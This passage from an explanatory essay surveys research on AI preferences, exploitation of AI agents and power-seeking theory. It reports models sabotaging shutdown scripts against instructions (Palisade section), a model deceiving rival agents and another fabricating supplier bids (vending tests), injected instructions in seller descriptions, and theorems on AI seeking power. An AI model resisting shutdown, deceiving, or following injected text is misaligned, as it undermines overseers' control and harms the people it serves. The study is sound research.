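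Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate the expected value, which doesn't depend on how the question is worded, and act on it. To check this, they had two other AI models classify the explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value, along with a sample of choices that followed it. Most of the older models had also calculated the expected value, but then chose based on details of the story instead. Among the choices that followed expected value, the share in which the model never engaged with the story rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. This evidence is suggestive, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

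If the explanation is right, newer models resemble maximisers on these questions because they carry out a learned routine, which may not extend to other decisions. Even with simple gambles, the routine had limits. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 per cent less to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10 per cent less at $10 and 24 per cent less at $10 million. This pattern is inconsistent with always maximising expected dollars, but it could come from a utility function that flattens out at large sums.

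Among the leading models, the Claude Opus models were the main exceptions to risk neutrality, although GLM-5.2 also departed from it. Opus 5 was more cautious when choosing for a person (certainty equivalent 7.98) than for itself (9.10), and it strongly avoided risk in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the certain 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. When the certain option was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the gamble because its average of 45 was higher.

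Opus 5.5 often refused to answer. It refused the question about independence 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the certain option came first, so the wording probably triggered many of the refusals.

The trend towards risk neutrality seems to conflict with Buchanan and Foster's finding that every model avoids risk, but differences between the tasks may explain this. The only scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse was a pension fund's investment decision, perhaps because their training text contains so much advice about prudent investing. Buchanan and Foster's models also had to answer without writing out any calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so they could not test whether models, like the people in Allais's examples, treat certainty differently from a high probability.

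A model may also pick up its preferences from the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, and said that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. That preference is no reason to think people like the first currency better, since 12 units are worth more than 11, but the models still favoured the first currency in their own choices. Newer models that calculate the values directly might be less influenced by such statements than these two older ones.

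### Do the preferences drive action?

The more a maximiser values an outcome, the more reason it has to write a better essay if doing so makes that outcome more likely. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models behave this way in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and saving people of various religions or nationalities, or animals of various species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back answers on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

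The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

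| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, or one the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| A request for a strong effort, or no such request | 76.8% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class", or that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause, or no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work in 8,400 comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 per cent). A plain request for effort did improve their work, so they were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility between outcomes didn't help, and reasoning didn't help on the essays.

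The models did worse work for harmful causes, even though those causes were no more real than the promised benefits. This suggests that the models took in the promises, but they may instead have learned to avoid helping harmful causes even in fiction. If so, they may never have believed that an essay would save a thousand lives, while a request for effort could work whether or not the prize was real. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

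In their work, these models therefore do not maximise the utility function that fits their forced choices. Some other function would fit their work, because one always does if outcomes include enough detail, but a model's answers to the forced choices would not help anyone find it. A strange or offensive ranking of nationalities is still a reason for concern if a model ever has to choose between people directly, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will try to bring about the outcomes it favours.

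Preferences affect some other kinds of behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is itself a choice between outcomes, so it resembles the original questions much more than writing a good translation does.

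*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers to one-off questions suggested more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their moves in strategic games did.

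## How can AI systems be exploited or steered in practice?

An AI system that satisfies all four axioms can still lose everything to someone who lies to it. Bales points out that people who exploit others usually rely on lies, threats or better information, and seldom on circular preferences. If someone convinces a maximiser that a worthless mine is full of gold, it will pay a high price for the mine.

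Nearly all known losses by AI agents come from false beliefs, blind spots and being too willing to do what people ask. None of the known losses is a clear case of inconsistent preferences.

A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences, but in commerce people mostly care about the owner's loss. A shop agent that gives away its stock has failed its owner, but it may be no worse off by its own preferences if it ranks pleasing customers above profit.

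### Control over the order of choices

It is possible to steer a group without paying, deceiving or threatening anyone. Suppose three board members rank three plans, best first:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

Each voter's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The chair puts two of the plans to a vote, then puts the winner against the third.

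| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Z against Y | Y |
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |

The plan that the chair holds back always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order.

If the voters look ahead, the results change, but the chair can still decide which option wins. If the first vote is between X and Z, Alice foresees that Z would then lose to Y, which she likes least, so she votes for X. X wins with Bob's support and then beats Y. A chair who wants X now has to start with X against Z. Of the other two orders, one still leads to Y and the other to Z.

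Each of these results is at least one member's favourite. The chair can do more damage with a fourth plan, W, which is the same as Z except that the company also pays the chair a fee. Every member ranks W just below Z. The chair first puts Z against Y, and Y wins. X then beats Y, and W beats X because Alice and Carol both rank Z, and therefore W, above X. The board ends up with W although all three members prefer Z. This amounts to a money pump through voting. It works only if the members don't look ahead. If they did, the board would end up with Y.

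Companies still decide by majority vote. Bales suggests that either this kind of exploitation is rarely a serious problem for them or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Both explanations are plausible. The exploitation requires a particular pattern of disagreement and a chair who knows about it, and members can object to the order of the votes. A board could avoid circular preferences by letting one director decide everything, but the others would lose their say. Developers who had several AI models vote on decisions would face the same choice.

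The order of offers can also affect a single buyer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which some AI agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as a particular dish and live music, and the result of a purchase is

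utility = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable offer at $18 is worth 40 − 18 = 22, and one at $15 is worth 25. An unsuitable offer at $10 is worth −10.

The researchers told the buying agents to maximise this utility. Yet every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some conditions. GPT-4.1 came closest to an even split, choosing the first contractor's offer 60 per cent of the time and the third contractor's 13 per cent of the time. In such a market, a business may gain more by replying faster than by improving its offer.

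Bansal and colleagues describe these agents as satisficing, meaning that they accept any option above a threshold and don't look for the best one. Their preferences can be consistent, so this weakness is closest to a blind spot, because the agents commit before they have seen what else is available.

Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, so these percentages don't measure how much the customers lost. Another experiment by the team suggests that the loss could be large. When the researchers gave buying agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, and then accept poor offers that arrive early.

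### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the program searches possible continuations before it moves. Its skill and single clear goal make it about as close to a maximiser as a real system gets within a game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to its weights.

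The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

They trained a second adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to possible positions before each move. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

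For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. It often detected the danger only one move before it lost its ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo clearly preferred winning throughout, but a flaw in how its network judged such groups gave it a false belief about its chances.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. These results are circular even though KataGo's preferences are not. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

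KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like these, and newer versions learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these versions. One won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which made 65,536 visits per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. Another found a different weakness in the December 2023 version and could induce it to give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo made 512 visits per move.

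The team also tried two defences of its own. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had enough search. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits of search. Second, they replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

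Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. The defences and extra search made some attacks harder, but each defence mainly protected against attacks that had appeared in training.

### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

People can exploit language models by talking to them, which they can't do with KataGo. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set up the project with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. Claude's instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the office chat system to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

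Claude lost money running a shop. Employees talked it into handing out many discount codes and giving away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, because it quoted prices without doing any research. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

These losses had different causes. Claude gave the discounts and gifts because it was too ready to agree, which Anthropic suspects came from training it to be helpful. The invented account was a false belief, and Claude sold the cubes cheaply because it didn't check the facts.

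One episode looks more like inconsistent preferences. An employee questioned the shop's 25 per cent staff discount, since about 99 per cent of customers were staff. Claude agreed this was an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have valued profit and pleasing people differently from one conversation to the next. Or it may have lost track of the decision, because it could not process the shop's whole history at once and depended on its notes.

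In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop did much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran it with improved instructions and tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was making Claude check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

Anthropic also added an AI manager. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. However, the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it shared many of the same weaknesses.

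Employees could still fool the shop. One exploited Claude's trust by claiming, falsely and without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the AI manager. Claude believed this, then made the result worse by confusing naming the manager with choosing one and announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead because they did not know that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Someone told them before they signed, and the shop lost nothing.

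Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The improvement in Anthropic's office is therefore hard to interpret. The company had changed the model, tools and instructions, and its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals.

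### Are newer models harder to cheat?

Newer and larger models are often, but not always, harder to cheat. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, some businesses' descriptions contained invented awards, false claims of popularity or text disguised as instructions to the buying agent. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often paid these businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks. Such tricks work either by giving the agent a false belief, as an invented award does, or by exploiting its readiness to follow instructions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted both kinds but was among the models most inclined to take the first offer, so an agent that resists dishonest descriptions can still be steered in other ways.

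A weaker agent can also do badly when nobody lies to it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees carried out the trades from one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

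On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people represented by Opus. Haiku seems to have been a worse bargainer, perhaps because it was worse at judging what the other side would accept. Nothing in these results suggests that its preferences were inconsistent. The market was not especially adversarial, so the gap might be different where sellers set out to deceive.

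Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and some suppliers try to take advantage of it. The score is averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on this test than the older Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted prices from honest suppliers that were about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

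The immediate cause was a false belief about the suppliers, but Andon Labs thinks memory was part of the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote so much that it had to condense its memory of past events more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. It did much better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 also behaved more honestly, but one pair of models is too few to tell whether honesty made it easier to cheat, especially since the memory problem could also explain its worse results.

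Models can also deceive each other. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a competition between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, in which each ran a vending machine and bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Undercutting them reduced its profit on each bottle by only one cent, from the 65 cents it would have made at the agreed price, and customers in this type of test almost always choose the cheapest option. The other two models had a false belief about what Sol would do, which an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could also have had.

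Getting better at bargaining can also make a model better at cheating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in the vending machine test, but made up bids from rival suppliers.

### Has anyone run a true money pump?

Nobody appears to have published a true money pump against a deployed model. To demonstrate one, an experimenter would first have to find a cycle in the model's choices that persists when the questions are repeated or reordered. The model, given all the relevant facts, would then have to pay for trades that take it round that cycle. The experimenter would also have to show that the model preferred to keep the money and wasn't just being agreeable.

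The forced-choice studies of language models come closest to the first step. They found a few circular preferences, many of which may have been near-ties, but the models were only answering questions and nothing was at stake.

In the second phase of Project Vend, employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than the market price. If the shop had kept selling, they could have resold the gold and repeated the trade, and the shop would have lost money each time. That would have looked like a money pump, but the cause would have been a mistake about the price of gold or too much eagerness to please. Employees also had little reason to look for cyclic preferences to exploit, because the shopkeeper would give away a tungsten cube to someone who asked.

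## Can a system that does not maximise still seek power?

Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch because that gives it the highest expected number of wins. A system can share this tendency without being a maximiser. Many other decision rules also favour the action that keeps the most outcomes available, provided they choose actions by their outcomes. The mathematics doesn't establish whether real systems will behave this way, because that depends on what training leads them to pursue.

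### One outcome on the left, three on the right

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to a dock, where the robot shuts down permanently. The right branch leads to a workshop, a library and a garden, and the robot can finish in any of them. The four outcomes have utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, and all 24 orders are equally likely.

The table gives the chance that the robot goes right under four rules. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5.

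| Utility of the dock | Maximiser | Satisficer | Seeks the worst outcome | Tosses a coin at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

The maximiser, the satisficer and the robot that seeks the worst outcome all choose a destination by its utility and ignore where it lies. Three of the four destinations are on the right, so they go right three times in four. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, such as looking for an outcome worth exactly 6. A robot that picked its destination at random would too. The coin-tosser doesn't, because it chooses between corridors rather than destinations.

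Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this result. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B. Their theorem takes a setting together with all its rearrangements, like the 24 orders above. It requires n ways of rearranging a setting that meet three conditions:

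- Whenever the system is more likely to end up in A than in B, each of the n rearrangements makes B more likely than A.
- Each rearranged setting is one that the system could have.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

So at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A, with ties counting for neither side. In the example, n is 3, because the dock's utility can be swapped with that of any of the three rooms on the right. The maximiser goes left in six of the 24 orders, and applying the three swaps to each of these gives 18 different orders in which it goes right. A robot that always goes left fails the first condition, because no change to its utilities makes it go right.

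A maximiser can tend to choose one branch even when the other offers more options. Suppose the left branch leads to one outcome for certain, while the right branch offers a choice of two gambles between two other outcomes. One gamble has odds of 70 to 30, and the other reverses them. If the utilities 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the three outcomes at random, a maximiser goes left two times in three, because it does so whenever the left outcome is worth 10 or 9. When the left outcome is worth 9, for example, the better gamble is worth only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

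Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training makes systems easier to retarget. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys and swords. DQN, an early reinforcement learning system, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the value of the items could send it elsewhere. A system that explored better could reach both a key in the first room and a sword in a nearby one. It would stay in the first room if the key was worth more and leave if the sword was worth more. Developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli expect useful systems to be highly retargetable. They describe as speculation the further claim that advanced training will produce systems that seek power over people.

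### What the system cares about

In the opening position of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every action except going down killed the character. An agent whose goal depended on where it ended up would go down for most such goals, because staying alive would let it reach far more of the game. If its goal depended only on which action it took first, it would usually die, because four of the five actions would be fatal.

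Turner found that the strength of the tendency depends heavily on what the utilities are assigned to. For example, a robot might press one of two buttons every minute for ten minutes. If it starts with the left button, its screen goes dark and later presses do nothing. If it starts with the right button, each of the nine later presses turns the screen red or green.

| What the utilities depend on | Possible outcomes after "left" | Possible outcomes after "right" |
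|---|---|---|
| Everything the screen shows | 1 | 512 |
| What the screen shows at the end | 1 | 2 |
| Everything the screen shows and every button press | 512 | 512 |

If the robot's utility depends on everything it sees, at least 512 times as many utility functions favour keeping control of the screen as losing it. If its utility depends only on the final colour, the ratio falls to two to one. If its utility can also depend on presses that do nothing, the tendency to favour control disappears. Shah's twitching robot counts as a maximiser because of utility functions of this last kind. So if we describe outcomes in enough detail that any behaviour counts as maximising, we can no longer predict that a maximiser will seek power.

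In 2023 Turner called this result correct but practically irrelevant to making AI safe, because it assumes that rewards are goals and that trained systems are optimal. He still thought such theorems might be informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan.

A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* proposes asking whether a system cares about what will happen in the future, instead of whether it acts like a von Neumann–Morgenstern maximiser. The discussion gives the example of a language model that training has made honest and helpful. Such a model may also prefer to remain so, which gives it some reason to protect its future influence unless other concerns override that reason. This is a better test for power-seeking than strict maximisation, because a system with inconsistent preferences can still care about next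 year, and a perfect maximiser may care only about its next movement.

### From most goals to one system

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these results are far too weak to support an argument for catastrophe. Power may be useful for most goals, but this doesn't mean that most agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He examines an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. The extension of this result to seizing resources at others' expense was only a conjecture.

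He also asks what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Suppose the left branch of the corridor led to nine harmless rooms with no way back. By the same counting, the robot would go left nine times in twelve, so the danger would be easy to remove. More plausibly, a capable agent would see that the nine rooms are much the same, and counting states would be a poor guide to what it will do. Anyone applying the theorems therefore needs a reason for treating some outcomes as different and others as equivalent.

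Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting the possible goals that favour seeking power doesn't show how likely a system is to have one of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes gives another possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes creates more ways to rearrange his values so that he favours a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Training likewise doesn't draw goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli could answer that their theorem is about how easily a change of reward redirects a system, and that developers do sometimes choose the wrong reward. That is a good reason to worry about mistakes in training, but the theorem can't show how common or how large they will be.

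In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption of random goals but reaches a weaker conclusion than the usual argument. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about complete ways the world could be. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain result, two others are gambles between two equally likely results, and all five results are different. If the agent's utility for each result is an independent draw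 from the same bell curve, it chooses the certain result about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent of the time. A gamble's value is the average of two utilities, which tends to be middling, so the certain result is more often the best of the three options, and also more often the worst.

When an agent makes a sequence of choices, Gallow finds two further biases, towards preserving its desires and towards having more choices later. The robot at the fork is an example of the second. But he finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. If an agent is very disruptive, for instance, its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction would.

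In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends what he calls a grain of truth in the claim that artificial agents seek power by default. He assumes a maximiser with randomly generated goals, and measures power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

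Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others a probability of 1/6.

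| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each agent picks the position with the higher expected utility, so the two agents disagree about which kind of power is worth more. An observer has to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will pick.

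Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants, unless its life without that power is already very good or the attempt to gain it has very large downsides. He therefore thinks the argument is informative about a system with a real chance of dominating everyone else, but much less so about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power carries serious risks.

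### Settling for enough

If the danger came from pushing too hard for the best result, designers could avoid it by building systems that settle for less. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets this goal once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't convert the universe into paperclips or repeatedly count the ten to make sure.

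Armstrong argues that a satisficer may not remain a satisficer if it can change itself. A paperclip maximiser would be expected to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer, so the satisficer could reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser. It could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work. That maximiser might keep making paperclips long after reaching the satisficer's target of nine.

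The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. A satisficer with a target of ten paperclips can meet it by becoming a maximiser or by making them by hand, and it has no preference between two acceptable plans. Its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, which the definition of a satisficer does not specify. If it chose at random, its chance of becoming a maximiser would equal the share of acceptable plans that involve becoming one. If it took the first acceptable plan it found, the outcome would depend on the order of its search. If it minimised effort, it would often make the paperclips by hand, but for a larger target the easiest plan might be to write a short program with an instruction to maximise.

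An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips is still a maximiser, though some readers preferred to define a satisficer this way. It would have a reason to raise its chance of having nine paperclips from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent and beyond. A low threshold can still make a system safer if the system finds modest plans first. Satisficing offers little protection when the target is so ambitious that only drastic plans meet it.

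### Sampling from the better plans

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another design, the quantilizer, whose safety does not depend on anyone recognising which plans are harmful. It starts from a base distribution, the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability.

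Let b(x) be the base probability of plan x. The quantilizer chooses a plan that it has kept with probability b(x)/q, and never chooses the others. (If a plan falls on the boundary, it keeps part of that plan's probability.) No plan is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If h(x) is the expected harm from plan x, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(x)h(x),

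where Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses x.

Suppose one in a million of the careful person's plans would cause a disaster. With q at 1 per cent, the quantilizer's risk of choosing one is at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan ranks near the top. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always chooses the plan with the highest score, even if that plan is disastrous.

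The bound is only useful while q is fairly large. If one in a billion of the person's plans would succeed at a very hard task, q has to be about a billionth to make success likely. The bound is then a thousand disasters per plan, so it limits nothing. Rerunning the quantilizer until it produces something impressive has a similar effect, because that amounts to choosing a smaller q.

The bound also depends on whether the quantilizer samples whole plans or single steps. If it samples a complete ten-step plan from the top half, no plan becomes more than twice as likely. If it samples each step separately from the top half, a particular sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. And the bound assumes that a plan does the same harm however often systems choose it. Selling a certain share may be harmless for one investor to do but ruinous if a million copies of a program do it at once.

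All of a quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantilizer starting from a uniform distribution over outcomes has the same tendency to seek power as a maximiser. At the fork in the corridor, with q at one half, it picks at random between the two best destinations and goes right three times in four. If it started instead from the choices of a person who went right 1 per cent of the time, it would go right at most 2 per cent of the time.

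Maier, Maier and David call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). They point out that training never produces an exact maximiser of its objective, since networks, training data and computing time are all limited. They still see a danger, because the objective is itself an imperfect measure of what people want. By Goodhart's law, optimising hard for such a measure can eventually make the real result worse, and nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen. They conclude that optimisation without a limit is liable to end in loss of control. Uncertainty about the turning point is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system would fail by seeking power. For that, they rely on the claim that power is useful for most goals.

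### Getting round obstacles

In 2023 Soares argued, without relying on utility functions or random goals, that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things. He meant "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, close to goal-directedness.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each has a 99 per cent chance of going as planned. A system that can't recover from a failure finishes the task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent of the time. A system that can recover from nine in ten failures has only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing the task at each step, so it finishes about 90 per cent of the time. With 1,000 steps, the first system almost never finishes, while the second still finishes about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody can list every obstacle in advance, so training on long tasks favours a general ability to get round them. But those obstacles can include controls on the system, such as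 a locked account, a spending limit or a person with an off switch.

The best reply is that persistence can have limits. A good builder finds another supplier when the bricks don't arrive but stops work when the client cancels the house, because the late delivery is an obstacle and the cancellation changes the task. An AI system could make the same distinction and stop persisting when its task ends. Soares's argument therefore supports goal-directedness within a task much better than it supports a lasting goal that the system would protect from its users. But the builder learned which barriers to respect. Training that rewards only finished work doesn't teach this, and penalties for crossing a limit work only when somebody notices.

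In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and much more often without that instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. In later tests by Palisade, however, some models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

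These results fit Soares's argument better than they fit a general desire to survive. The models had a short task, shutdown would have interrupted it, and clearer instructions greatly changed the behaviour of at least some of them. A model without a consistent utility function can still commit this kind of sabotage if its habit of finishing tasks is stronger than its habit of obeying the instruction to stop.

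### Effective plans

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac locates the danger in the search for plans that work. In a story published in 2022, someone asks a language model how to get a lot of paperclips quickly. The model has no goals and only produces good answers to questions. One good answer is a program that repeatedly calls the model to work out and carry out further steps, since a capable model is useful for almost any project. The user runs the program. The plan is dangerous because it is so effective, even though only the user wants paperclips.

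In a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to test millions of drugs. A person who carried out that plan would do the same damage.

Thorstad replies that language models understand requests too well to make this mistake. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and said that its purpose was to save lives. This is a fair objection to the idea that a machine would take every instruction literally, but his test is weak evidence because GPT-4o is an old model and was only describing what it would do. The plan it rejected was also obviously monstrous, while the plans that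 worry Veedrac may look reasonable at every step.

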